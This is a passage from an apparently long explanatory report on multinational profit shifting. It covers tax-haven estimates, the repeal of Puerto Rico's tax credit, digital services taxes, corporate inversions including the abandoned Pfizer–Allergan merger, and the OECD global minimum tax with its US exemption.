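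Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their method does not have this flaw. They use a different measure from the same US surveys, profit-type return, which excludes income from other affiliates. The equivalent statistics from other countries exclude it too. Blouin and Robinson accept that this measure is better than the one Zucman used before and find that its total is very close to that of their own preferred measure, although the two can differ widely for single countries. The reply therefore seems right about the global total, but the breakdown by haven is less reliable.

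Part of the objection still holds. Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands record less profit for US-owned affiliates than the United States records for the same affiliates. Tørsløv and colleagues assume the US figures are correct and raise the havens' figures to match. Blouin and Robinson object to inferring missing profit this way, since the two sets of figures may follow different accounting rules.

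Tørsløv and colleagues defend the correction by noting that US figures agree well with those of non-haven countries. They add that, without it, the world's parent companies would appear to earn more from their foreign affiliates than those affiliates make. Even if the correction is wrong, the estimate for 2015 falls only to $507 billion, about 30 per cent of foreign profits.

### Patents and tax competition

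In *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, Scott Hodge, who led the US think tank the Tax Foundation for over two decades, makes the broader objection that the study's 2018 draft left patents and other intangible assets out of its measure of capital. A business with valuable patents can earn large profits with few workers, so a high ratio of profits to wages does not necessarily mean that profit was moved in from elsewhere. Hodge compares Facebook, with about 25,000 employees and a market value of over $500 billion, with General Motors, which had about 180,000 employees and was worth a tenth as much.

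The comparison shows that the ratio of profit to wages varies between industries, but Facebook employs the people who write its software, while an Irish affiliate that holds a patent may own rights to work that others did in California. The published version of the study examines US firms, whose affiliates in havens made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages in 2015, against 46 cents elsewhere. It found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending explained little of the gap. The statistical test is weak because the public data separate only seven haven countries or regions. But havens had only 8 per cent of the research staff at US firms' foreign affiliates in 2014, so research done there clearly cannot account for most of the profit.

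Hodge also blames patent boxes, special low tax rates on income from patents and similar assets, which several of the European havens had in 2015. But he cites an EU study that found patent boxes mostly attracted patents without a matching increase in inventors or research. Patent boxes therefore explain why firms shifted profit to those countries, but they are little evidence that firms earned the profit there.

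Finally, he objects to the word "haven". Ireland and the Netherlands have ordinary corporate tax systems and belong to the EU, and he calculates that 78 per cent of the tax that EU countries lost went to other EU countries. He considers this legitimate competition, like that between New York and Florida. That is a reasonable position on whether governments should object, but it has little bearing on how much profit moved.

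### The range that remains

Lower estimates also come from studies of individual firms' accounts, which measure how reported profits respond to tax rates. Blouin and Robinson cite a typical estimate that a country cutting its tax rate from 35 to 25 per cent attracts 8 per cent more profit. Many of these studies depend on company registers that don't cover the havens. Tørsløv and colleagues could locate only 17 per cent of multinationals' 2012 profits using Orbis, a commercial database widely used for this work. Apple earned €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but its subsidiaries in the database accounted for only €2 billion.

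The best-supported range for 2015 is still 22 to 43 per cent of foreign profits, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent of all corporate profit. Estimates of the global tax loss differ less than the argument about US data suggests. A 2015 OECD estimate, which Blouin and Robinson quote, put the loss at 4 to 10 per cent of corporate tax revenue, and the 8.4 per cent that Tørsløv and colleagues found for that year is within that range. But the main estimates share an author, Gabriel Zucman, so their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

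Multinational firms shifted about $1 trillion of taxable profit into tax havens in 2023, while most of their research staff and parent companies stayed elsewhere. US parents owned about half of the profit shifted in 2015, and EU parents slightly more than a quarter, so a few governments could have taxed most of it. The shifted share began rising around 1980 and first fell clearly in 2021. Even then the response was only partly effective, because firms based outside the United States shifted as large a share in 2023 as in 2015.

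## Why firms stay in large markets

Multinational firms book a quarter of their foreign profits in countries that have 6 per cent of their foreign employees. The figures come from the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026), which combine the tax reports of more than 9,400 large groups for 2023. The OECD classes 29 jurisdictions as "investment hubs" because their stock of inward foreign investment exceeds 150 per cent of GDP, and sorts the rest by income. The table gives each category's percentage of the groups' foreign totals.

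| | Profit | Employees | Tangible assets | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment hubs | 25 | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| Other high-income countries | 30 | 36 | 41 | 44 |
| Middle-income countries | 28 | 44 | 30 | 29 |

On these figures, firms reported five times as much profit per employee in the hubs as in other high-income countries. Most of their workers and equipment were in ordinary economies, where they also paid most of their tax.

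The hubs' share of profit is probably overstated, because some of these reports count dividends twice and holding shares is the most common activity of companies in the hubs. The OECD's definition of a hub does not mention tax, so the hubs are not quite the same as tax havens. The hubs' share of assets may not show where the assets are, because the reports assign property to the country where its owner is resident for tax. An airliner owned by a leasing company in a hub can count as the hub's asset wherever it flies. These problems don't much affect the count of employees, which is the best evidence that people moved far less than profit did.

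### The end of the Puerto Rican tax break

*Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) tests whether a government can close a tax haven without losing real activity, as one might expect if firms were there only on paper. It studies a haven that the United States created and then closed.

Puerto Rico is a US territory, but US tax law treats it as foreign. From 1921 the United States exempted US firms' income from affiliates there, and in 1976 Congress replaced the exemption with an almost equally generous tax credit, under section 936 of the tax code. A drug company could use Puerto Rico much as Alder uses its island, by deducting research costs on the mainland and assigning the patent to an untaxed affiliate. Congress stopped this practice in 1982, but the rules on prices between affiliates remained lax until 1986. In 1993 congressional auditors reported that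 the credit cost about $25,000 per Puerto Rican employee, more than the average employee earned. Congress repealed the credit in 1996 and phased it out over ten years.

The repeal raised the affected firms' effective tax rates by about 5 to 6 percentage points relative to those of other firms. To see why this could reduce investment on the mainland, suppose a factory in Ohio would earn 8 per cent a year before tax, the tax rate is 35 per cent, and the firm can book half the profit in Puerto Rico.

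$$\text{Return without the haven: } 8 \times (1 - 0.35) = 5.2\ \text{per cent}$$

$$\text{Return with the haven: } 4 \times (1 - 0.35) + 4 = 6.6\ \text{per cent}$$

If investors want at least 6 per cent, the firm builds the factory only while the haven is open.

Suárez Serrato compared firms that had used the credit with similar firms that had not. The two groups had followed similar paths before the repeal. Afterwards, the firms that had used the credit cut their worldwide investment by 10 per cent relative to the others, raised the foreign share of that investment by 12 per cent, and cut their US employment by 6.7 per cent. The 682 firms with Puerto Rican affiliates employed close to 11 million people in the United States, so a 6.7 per cent cut would be roughly 740,000 jobs.

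He then ranked counties by the share of local establishments that belonged to affected firms. The repeal reduced employment growth by 7.2 percentage points more in a county three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, and the difference was still there 15 years later.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier version, which reported a 38 per cent fall in domestic investment and a loss of 1.0 million jobs. The method also compares affected firms with others, so if competitors took over some of their business, the country as a whole lost fewer jobs than the affected firms did.

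Puerto Rico was also an unusual haven because firms could bring profits home from it at once without paying US tax, while other havens only let them postpone the tax. *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?* (Garrett and Suárez Serrato, 2019) found that the affected firms lost market value and did not expand into other havens, which suggests that they had no good substitute. When firms do have a good substitute, Suárez Serrato expects them to shift their profits on paper again and keep their factories where they are.

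The claim that firms move only their profits on paper therefore holds only while they have somewhere to move them. The tax saved in Puerto Rico had made some mainland investment worthwhile, and when Congress ended the saving, firms dropped part of that investment or made it abroad. Still, most of their American jobs stayed. Congress took 20 years to repeal the 1976 credit and allowed ten more for the phase-out. It could have ended the credit at any time but lacked the political will.

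### Taxing the sale

A firm can move its patents offshore but not its customers. A country with many customers can therefore tax or fine a foreign firm for what it does in that market, wherever the firm is registered. *AI regulation* recounts that competition authorities in the United States and the EU already prosecute cartels that raise prices at home, even if the companies made their agreement abroad. A firm has to take a fine seriously if it wants to keep selling in that market.

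Ordinary corporate tax is a poor way to use this power. A country can usually tax a foreign firm's business profit only if the firm has a physical presence there, but a search engine can sell advertising there without one. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* attributes the spread of digital services taxes in Europe to frustration with this requirement. These taxes take a percentage of a company's revenue from a country's users. Britain charges 2 per cent on search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and Spain charges 3 per cent on advertising and the sale of user data.

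Suppose a platform earns €100 million from advertising to people in Spain and must pay a 3 per cent tax on that revenue. It owes €3 million whether it books the profit in Dublin or Bermuda. That is a tenth of its profit if the profit is €30 million, but 60 per cent if the profit is only €5 million. Taxing revenue is crude because it ignores costs, but the tax is hard to avoid because shifting profit does not change the bill.

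Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion from digital services taxes in 2025, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA is a technology industry association that opposes the taxes, so it has no obvious reason to understate the total. That is much less than the $267 billion that governments lost to profit shifting in 2023, but the companies paid it and stayed. They could also recover some of the cost. The Tax Foundation, which also opposes the taxes, reports that Apple, Amazon and Google passed the British tax on to their customers.

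The companies' home government resisted more effectively. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due. Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), a commentary hostile to such taxes, attributes the decision to a US threat to raise tariffs. It adds that India dropped a tax on digital advertising and that Malaysia agreed not to tax US social media platforms.

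Canada had power over Google and Meta because of its market, but the United States had more power over Canada because Canadian exporters depend on American buyers. So the episode is poor evidence that the companies themselves could have defeated the tax by leaving.

The European taxes have so far survived similar pressure. *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), a post for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, describes a threat in April 2026 to impose a "big tariff" on Britain and another in June to impose a 100 per cent tariff on any country planning such a tax. By October the United States had opened trade investigations into France, Italy, Spain and Austria that could end in tariffs, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Insider, a Russian-language news site.

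António Costa, the president of the European Council, has nevertheless proposed an EU-wide tax on companies with more than €750 million in annual revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that every member state would have to agree, and that Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. The European Commission first proposed a similar plan in 2018.

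### Meta's news block in Canada

Companies do sometimes leave. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires Meta and Google to pay publishers for using their news. Google agreed to pay Canadian news outlets C$100 million and received an exemption. Meta avoided the payments by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

This was only a partial exit. Meta gave up news in Canada but kept its Canadian users and the advertising it sells to reach them. It argued that news was worth too little to its platforms, which the head of the Canadian Association of Broadcasters disputes in *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026). The length of the block is better evidence than Meta's own claim, since Meta would hardly have gone without Canadian news for more than three years if the loss had seriously hurt its business.

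The Act and the block were both still in force in November 2026. *Miller declines comment on reported Meta deal to restore news content* (Karadeglija, 2026) relays a Politico report, based on an unnamed official, that the two sides had come close to a deal. In return for an exemption, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial agreements with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes money under the Act.

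The deal was reportedly part of trade talks with the United States, which Canada broke off in August. In early November, a Meta executive still hoped to settle the matter through those talks by the end of the year (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Marc Miller, the responsible minister, would not discuss the negotiations, but *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that he had recently conceded that the Act and a similar law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Meta may still get most of what it wanted with the US government's help.

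### Comply, evade or leave

Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold model these choices as a single game in *AI regulation*. They built the model to forecast how countries will regulate AI, but most of their examples come from older technologies.

A firm in this game can comply, evade, or withdraw from the market. Evading means moving an activity to a country with easier rules while still serving customers in the first country. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its rules abroad.

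Google Books is an example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. European copyright law did not cover copying done in America. Microsoft also succeeded at first, when a US appeals court ruled that it did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in European data centres. But in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it.

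The article sets the game out in words, but invented numbers make the firm's choice easier to follow. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year in a country and a new rule would cost it 15. Complying leaves it with 85. Moving the activity abroad costs 5, which leaves 95 if the government does nothing. If the government extends its rules and fines the firm 40, it keeps 55. With $p$ as the chance that the government does this, evasion pays when

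$$95 - 40p > 85, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 0.25$$

The firm should evade only if it thinks the chance is below one in four. Leaving would earn it nothing, so a threat to leave over this rule is a bluff. The threat becomes credible if complying would cost more than the whole market is worth, or if the firm can drop the regulated part of its business and keep the rest, as Meta did. Google had less room to do this because removing news would make its search engine worse.

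A firm can leave a country more easily when it has little property there for the government to seize, and when the country provides only a small part of its sales. It may even accept a loss in a small market to discourage larger ones from copying a rule it opposes. Firms sometimes leave large markets too. Google and Meta both left China because they would not accept some of the government's requirements.

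A firm that moves its activities to a lenient country brings jobs and exports, so that country has a reason to keep its rules lenient. One cited example is Ireland, whose opposition to an EU digital tax fits this pattern. Governments can respond by agreeing on common rules. The firm then has fewer places to move to, and withdrawal becomes more expensive because it would have to give up several markets at once.

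One large market's rules can sometimes change what a firm sells worldwide. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in new iPhones everywhere, though it could have kept its own design for other countries. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because firms know that governments can respond.

### What held the firms in place

Firms moved patents and the profit on them to Puerto Rico, and Meta withdrew one kind of content from Canada. The customers stayed where they were, so Spain could tax advertising revenue wherever the seller was based. Firms could in principle have moved skilled staff and infrastructure, but they would have had to hire, train and build again elsewhere. They moved some of this activity at the margin after the repeal of Puerto Rico's tax break raised their taxes substantially.

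Courts mattered even when firms moved only the legal ownership of an asset, such as a patent. A patent is valuable only where a court will enforce it, and an owner will not assign it to an affiliate in a country where someone might take it. Suárez Serrato cites research finding that havens attract foreign investment only if they are well governed. He adds that US firms considered Puerto Rico safe for their intellectual property partly because its legal system is part of the US federal system.

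The home state could tax these firms, as Congress did when it repealed the credit, but it also defended them abroad. Google and Meta escaped Canada's digital services tax without leaving the country because the United States threatened tariffs on their behalf. A firm with no home country would have had to make its own threat, and it could only have threatened to withhold its services.

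## Pfizer, Allergan and the US rules on moving headquarters

The United States could tax Apple's accumulated foreign profits in 2017 because Apple's parent company was still American. Some US firms had already acquired a foreign parent to avoid such taxes. In a corporate inversion, a US company becomes the subsidiary of a foreign one on paper, usually through a merger. The US company's former shareholders keep most of the combined business, and its managers and operations usually stay where they are.

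The first known corporate inversion was in 1983, when McDermott International, an engineering and construction company, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) counts 60 completed inversions from 1983 through 2015.

### What a foreign parent was worth

Until the 2017 tax law, a group with a US parent owed 35 per cent US tax on its worldwide profits, less a credit for foreign tax. It could postpone most of the tax on its foreign profits, as Apple did. A group with a foreign parent generally owed US tax only on its American profits.

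Suppose a group earns 100 in a country that taxes profit at 12.5 per cent, and brings the money home.

$$\text{Tax with a US parent: } 12.5 + (35 - 12.5) = 35$$

$$\text{Tax with a foreign parent: } 12.5$$

An inversion could also let a firm use foreign profits that it had kept abroad for years to avoid the US tax. The firm's foreign subsidiaries lent the money directly to the new parent. Tax lawyers called this a hopscotch loan because it jumped over the US company.

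Inverted firms could also reduce the tax on their US profits through earnings stripping. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2016) describes how a US subsidiary can give its foreign parent an IOU as a dividend. The subsidiary has borrowed no new money, but it now owes interest, which it deducts from its US profit. The parent passes the IOU to an affiliate in a low-tax country, which collects the interest. An IOU for $1,000 at 5 per cent produces $50 of interest a year, which cuts the US tax bill by $17.50 at a 35 per cent tax rate. Groups with a US parent had less use for this method because the United States usually taxed their foreign subsidiaries' interest income immediately.

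The Congressional Budget Office used the accounts of companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014, and were profitable before and after, to estimate how much tax they saved. Their worldwide tax fell from an average of 29 per cent of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18 per cent in the year after. Worldwide tax fell by $45 million per company and US tax by $65 million, so tax paid to other countries rose by about $20 million. This suggests that the companies had moved profit out of the United States as well as freeing their foreign profit from US tax. Results varied widely, and some companies paid a larger share of their earnings in tax after inverting.

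When a company inverted, its shareholders had to pay capital gains tax when they exchanged their old shares for shares in the foreign parent, and the company could lose government contracts.

### Section 7874

In early inversions, a US company set up a foreign subsidiary and had the subsidiary acquire it, so the company needed no foreign partner. A wave of these deals between 1999 and 2002 led Congress to pass the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which applied retroactively from March 2003.

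The act added section 7874 to the tax code, under the heading *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. The outcome depends on how much of the new foreign parent belongs to the US company's former shareholders because of their old shares:

- At 80 per cent or more, the United States taxes the new parent as a US company, wherever it is registered.
- From 60 per cent to just under 80, it accepts the parent as foreign. But for ten years the US company cannot use losses or most credits to reduce the tax on gains from moving assets out to foreign affiliates.
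- Below 60 per cent, the section does not apply.

A group is exempt if it does substantial business in the new parent's country. Under guidance issued in 2012, it must have at least a quarter of its employees, tangible assets and income there. Tax treaties provide no other exemption because the statute overrides them.

A company that merged with its own subsidiary failed the test because its old shareholders owned all of the new parent. Inversions stopped briefly, then resumed in 2005, with firms instead merging with existing foreign companies whose owners would hold more than 20 per cent of the combined company. The foreign company therefore had to be worth more than a quarter as much as the US company, but it could still be much smaller.

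Seven companies inverted in 2012, more than in any previous year. In the first nine months of 2014, ten more announced they were considering it. These ten had combined assets of about $300 billion, more than the combined assets of all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous 20 years. More than half of the $300 billion belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which wanted to merge with AstraZeneca of Britain but could not agree on terms.

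In September 2014 the Treasury made the ownership test harder to pass and restricted hopscotch loans. Only four of the ten companies went ahead with their inversions. Foreign companies bought three of the other six, which had a similar effect on tax but ended American control. The Congressional Budget Office considers such a takeover more likely than an inversion to move real activity out of the country, so blocking inversions may have encouraged some of that activity to leave.

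### The Pfizer–Allergan merger

The 2014 rules took away much of the benefit of a deal in the 60–80 per cent range, but firms could still aim for less than 60. In October 2015, when news came out that Pfizer was talking to the Irish-registered drug company Allergan, Fortune (2015) worked out what this would require. Pfizer was worth about $220 billion and Allergan about $120 billion, so at market prices Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 65 per cent of the combined company. To get their share down to 60 per cent, Pfizer would have to pay at least $147 billion for Allergan:

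$$\frac{220}{220 + 147} \approx 60\%$$

The tax rules therefore gave Pfizer a reason to pay $27 billion more than the market price for Allergan. On 23 November Pfizer (2015) announced a merger that valued Allergan at about $160 billion, including its debts. Pfizer's shareholders would own about 56 per cent of the combined company if they took the maximum of $12 billion in cash for some of their shares. The Treasury had issued more rules four days earlier, but they dealt with other techniques, such as adding assets to the foreign partner to make it look bigger.

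Allergan was legally the buyer. One of its subsidiaries would merge into Pfizer, and Allergan would change its name to Pfizer plc and keep its Irish domicile. The combined company would have its operational headquarters in New York and list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. All 11 of Pfizer's directors would sit on the 15-member board, and Pfizer's chief executive would run the company. Pfizer expected an effective tax rate of 17–18 per cent. It also gave business reasons for the merger, including savings of more than $2 billion over three years.

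Allergan was Irish mainly on paper. Its managers ran it from New Jersey, and it had grown by buying American companies. Under section 7874, such purchases made a foreign company a more useful partner for the next inversion, because a larger foreign company could merge with a larger US one. A foreign company worth 100 could merge with a US company worth just under 150 and leave the US shareholders with less than 60 per cent of the combined company. That company, worth about 250, could then merge with a US company worth almost 375.

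The Treasury ended this on 4 April 2016. Its new rule excluded from the ownership test any shares in the foreign company that came from acquiring US companies in the three years before the latest deal was signed. In an example by the law firm Jones Day (2016), a foreign company worth $100 buys two US companies and then merges with a third, worth $150. Under the new rule, shares from the first two purchases do not count, so the third company's shareholders are treated as owning $150 out of $250, or 60 per cent.

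Allergan's recent deals included mergers worth $66 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion, according to Fortune's *Here’s Why Allergan Shares Are Tanking* (2016). The excluded shares came out of Allergan's 44 points and out of the total, while Pfizer's 56 points stayed the same. If $x$ is the number of points removed, then

$$\text{Pfizer's share} = \frac{56}{100 - x}$$

| Points removed from Allergan's 44 | Points still counted | Pfizer's share | Treatment under section 7874 |
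|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 56% | Foreign company, no penalties |
| 7 | 93 | 60% | Foreign company, with penalties |
| 20 | 80 | 70% | Foreign company, with penalties |
| 30 | 70 | 80% | US company |

These numbers of points are illustrations, but the merger agreement suggests the real one. As Fortune describes it, either side could withdraw if a change in US law would cause the combined company to be taxed as a US company, which happens at 80 per cent. On 6 April, two days after the Treasury acted, Pfizer (2016) announced that the companies had ended the merger because the new measures qualified as an "Adverse Tax Law Change". They had apparently concluded that the rule removed at least 30 points, or more than two-thirds of Allergan's stake. Because they ended the agreement by mutual consent, neither company had to prove that the rule had this effect.

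Pfizer paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses. Allergan's shares had fallen 22 per cent in after-hours trading on the day the Treasury announced the rules, but the company kept its Irish domicile. BioWorld reported that Allergan expected the rules to have no material effect on its tax rate, because the Treasury had aimed them at current and future deals.

### The Texas ruling and the final regulations

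Allergan's chief executive, Brent Saunders, said the Treasury had done "a very fine job at constructing a temporary rule to stop this deal". US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect. The Treasury published this rule as a proposal but also issued the same text as a temporary regulation that applied immediately.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the Texas Association of Business sued over the temporary rule. On 29 September 2017 a federal court in Texas struck it down because the government had skipped the public comment stage. The court rejected the groups' claim that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, since section 7874 expressly allows regulations that "treat stock as not stock".

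The government appealed while continuing with the ordinary rulemaking procedure. In July 2018 the IRS issued the final regulations, *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018), which kept the three-year rule with minor changes. The IRS rejected a comment that the rule had targeted one pending transaction, saying that it addressed a wider practice of serial acquisitions. The rule's wording does cover that wider practice, but Pfizer's deal was by far the largest it stopped.

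The businesses won in court almost 18 months after Pfizer had given up the merger. A company planning a deal of that size could hardly wait for a court to decide where it would owe tax. The rule therefore worked even though the Treasury had issued it unlawfully, and the government had time to correct the procedure afterwards.

### High US taxes as the cause

Many critics of the US tax system blamed it for inversions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis made this argument in *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out*, pointing to the combination of a high tax rate and a tax on worldwide profits, which most competing countries did not impose. On this view, Congress should have changed the tax system instead of making it harder to leave.

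The mix of industries supports this view. Drug companies, insurers, and oil and gas drilling firms accounted for 23 of the 60 inversions up to 2015. The United States taxed much of their foreign income immediately, including royalties and some insurance and oil income, so they gained more than most companies from having a foreign parent.

But high taxes do not fully explain inversions. The St. Louis article notes that US companies' effective tax rates were far below the official rate. The nine drug companies that had inverted by 2015 held only about 3 per cent of their industry's assets in 2011, although their competitors faced the same tax system. The number of inversions also rose and fell while the federal rate stayed at 35 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office cites a study of the 2002 inversions in which much of the tax benefit seemed to come from using debt to move American profits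 abroad. Exempting foreign profits from US tax would not have removed that benefit.

The 2017 tax law cut the corporate tax rate and exempted most foreign profits, so companies saved less tax by having a foreign parent. It also raised a special tax on executives' shares in inverting companies and denied shareholders of some inverted companies the lower tax rate on dividends.

The 2017 tax law's effect on inversions is hard to separate from that of the Treasury's rules. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply four completed inversions in 2014 and give seven in 2015 and at least six in 2016, so the earlier rules had stopped the largest deals without reducing the number much. These figures end before the 2017 law. The law firm Shearman & Sterling's *Final Regulations on Inversions* (July 2018) reported that inversions had slowed in recent years and credited the Treasury's measures, some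 of which predated the tax law. The final regulations came out only seven months after the law, which was too early to judge the law's effect.

### What an inversion moved

In a completed inversion, the parent company's legal home moved abroad, and US tax on the group's foreign profits ended. The group also moved some of its American profits abroad through interest payments. The headquarters often stayed in the United States, along with the existing business and most of the shareholders. Pfizer's merger would have followed the same pattern, with an Irish parent and a chief executive in New York.

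The United States could still reach these companies because it did not have to treat a company registered abroad as foreign. Under section 7874, it looked at who had owned the business before the merger. It could do this without Ireland's help, and an Irish parent with a large American business could hardly ignore the result. But the government mostly chose to leave completed inversions alone, as it did with Allergan.

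The US government took about 17 years to get from the first wave of inversions in 1999 to the rule that stopped Pfizer in 2016, or 33 years counting from McDermott's move to Panama. Congress acted within five years of the first wave, but firms found another route a year later. The Treasury could act much faster in 2016 because Congress had already given it the power to decide which shares counted.

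## The global minimum tax

The United States could stop Pfizer's merger by itself, but profit shifting is harder for one country to stop. A country that taxes its multinationals more heavily gives them a reason to move their headquarters, and any tax haven that keeps its rate low gains business. Governments have therefore tried to act together, mostly through the OECD.

### From transfer prices to a minimum rate

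In 1992 a European Commission committee proposed a minimum corporate tax rate of 30 per cent throughout the EU, but member states never adopted it. The OECD's 2013–2015 project on base erosion and profit shifting instead produced 15 measures, which most high-tax countries began to apply in 2016. The OECD predicted that they would make this kind of tax planning "ineffective", but firms still shifted about a third of their foreign profits in 2023.

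Gidron and colleagues suggest one reason is that the project mainly tried to enforce the arm's length principle more strictly. It set no minimum tax, so firms still gained by getting around the rules. Gidron and colleagues cite studies in which stricter checks on transfer prices mainly seemed to create more work for tax professionals.

In October 2021 over 135 jurisdictions joined a tax plan with two parts, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. Pillar One would give more taxing rights to the countries where a firm's customers are. Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, as Mondaq's *What Now?* explains, and sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent in each country where they operate. Countries do not have to adopt the tax, but they accept that other members may apply it to their companies.

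A minimum tax makes transfer prices matter less. German auditors may never settle whether €18 is the right fee for the Alder name, but Alder gains less from a high fee if it must pay 15 per cent on the island. Alder still gains something, because the German rate in that example is 30 per cent.

### Who collects the top-up

Suppose Alder has grown large enough for the rules to cover it. Alder Brands earns 100 on its island, which now charges 5 per cent tax. The group owes a top-up to bring the rate to 15 per cent:

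$$(15\% - 5\%) \times 100 = 10$$

The island has the first claim and can collect the 10 through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Canada, where the parent company is, collects the money under the income inclusion rule. If Canada has not adopted that rule, a country where the group has an intermediate holding company can apply it instead. If no such country does, the undertaxed profits rule lets the other countries where Alder operates share the 10 under a formula based on its employees and tangible assets in each.

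| Who has adopted the rules | Island collects | Canada collects | Germany and Vietnam collect | Alder pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All except the island | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only Germany and Vietnam | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Under earlier attempts at cooperation, an island that stayed out could attract firms from havens that had joined. Under the minimum tax, Alder pays 15 in every case, so the island would lose 10 in revenue by staying out without saving Alder any tax. Canada has no reason to stay out either, since Germany and Vietnam would collect the money instead.

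By October 2025 more than 65 countries had begun implementing the 2021 deal, according to Finance News Network's *Global Tax Deal Revised with US Concerns Addressed*. Liechtenstein, one of the 41 havens in the profit-shifting estimates, has applied the minimum tax since 1 January 2024, according to its government.

A haven might still try to tax only groups that would otherwise owe the top-up elsewhere, and keep its low rate for everyone else. In September 2026 the OECD's members agreed that taxes restricted in this way will generally not count towards the 15 per cent. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* adds that they planned more guidance on discriminatory taxes by the end of the year.

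The rules also include an allowance for real activity. A group can subtract a percentage of its local payroll and tangible assets from the profit that the top-up applies to. Suppose the 100 comes from a factory instead of a trademark, and the allowance is 20. The top-up is then

$$(15\% - 5\%) \times (100 - 20) = 8$$

The group pays 13 in total. Alder Brands has almost no staff or equipment, so its allowance would be close to zero. The rules therefore remove most of the benefit of a low rate for a company that exists mostly on paper, but still let countries use low taxes to compete for factories and jobs.

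In January 2026 the OECD's members gave countries more room for this competition. *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (OECD, 2026) lets a group count some tax incentives for local spending or production as tax paid. The usual cap is 5.5 per cent of payroll or depreciation, whichever is greater. If the factory's payroll is 40 and its depreciation is lower, the group can count up to 2.2, which would cut the top-up from 8 to about 6.2.

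### The American exemption

The US government joined the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the minimum tax into law. On the first day of his new term in January 2025, President Trump withdrew the United States from the project by executive order. His administration objected most to the undertaxed profits rule. Under that rule, if tax credits reduced a US company's tax on its American profits to 10 per cent, other countries could collect some or all of the missing 5 per cent from its subsidiaries.

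In May 2025 the House of Representatives proposed a retaliatory tax, section 899, in Trump's main budget bill. As Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes, it would have raised US taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". These included the undertaxed profits rule and digital services taxes.

The threat worked within weeks. On 26 June the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a deal with the other G7 governments and asked Congress to drop section 899. Two days later the G7 (2025) confirmed that US groups would be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on domestic and foreign profits alike. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding.

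The other members of the OECD agreement had to accept the deal. Some, including EU member states, were still objecting in December, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. More than 145 countries agreed to a "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026.

The exemption is open in principle to groups from any country that meets the OECD's conditions. The country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 per cent. It must also tax its companies' foreign income broadly, with no material risk that their total foreign profits will be taxed at less than 15 per cent. In January 2026 the United States was the only country listed as qualifying.

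The exemption covers financial years from 2026, so US groups still owe any top-up for 2024 and 2025. They also remain subject to domestic top-up taxes. If Alder's parent were American, the island could still collect its 10, but if it didn't, Canada, Germany and Vietnam could not collect the money instead.

Each country generally has to write the exemption into its own law. In early 2026 Britain announced legislation that would apply retroactively from 1 January, according to Macfarlanes' *The Pillar Two "Side-by-Side" Safe Harbour* (2026). The EU planned to treat the package as consistent with exemptions already in its minimum tax directive, because amending the directive would have been politically difficult. Liechtenstein's government attached the package to a bill amending the country's minimum tax law.

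### Tax sovereignty and the reopened gap

The US Treasury defended the exemption by saying that the deal recognises US sovereignty over "the worldwide operations of U.S companies" and other countries' sovereignty over business within their borders (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *Treasury announces U.S. exemption from global minimum business tax*, 2026). US companies already pay American minimum taxes on their domestic and foreign profits, so the OECD rules would have subjected them to two systems.

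The sovereignty argument is strong when other countries would tax profit earned in the United States, but much weaker when a US group books the profit in Bermuda. The January package includes a second, narrower exemption that protects only profits in the parent company's own country. That exemption alone would have met the main American objection without exempting any profit in tax havens.

The case for the wider exemption therefore depends on whether the American minimum taxes serve the same purpose. The main difference is that the OECD rules test each country separately, while the US tax on foreign profits largely pools countries together. Suppose a US group earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent and 100 in Germany, which taxes it at 30 per cent.

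$$\frac{5 + 30}{200} = 17.5\%$$

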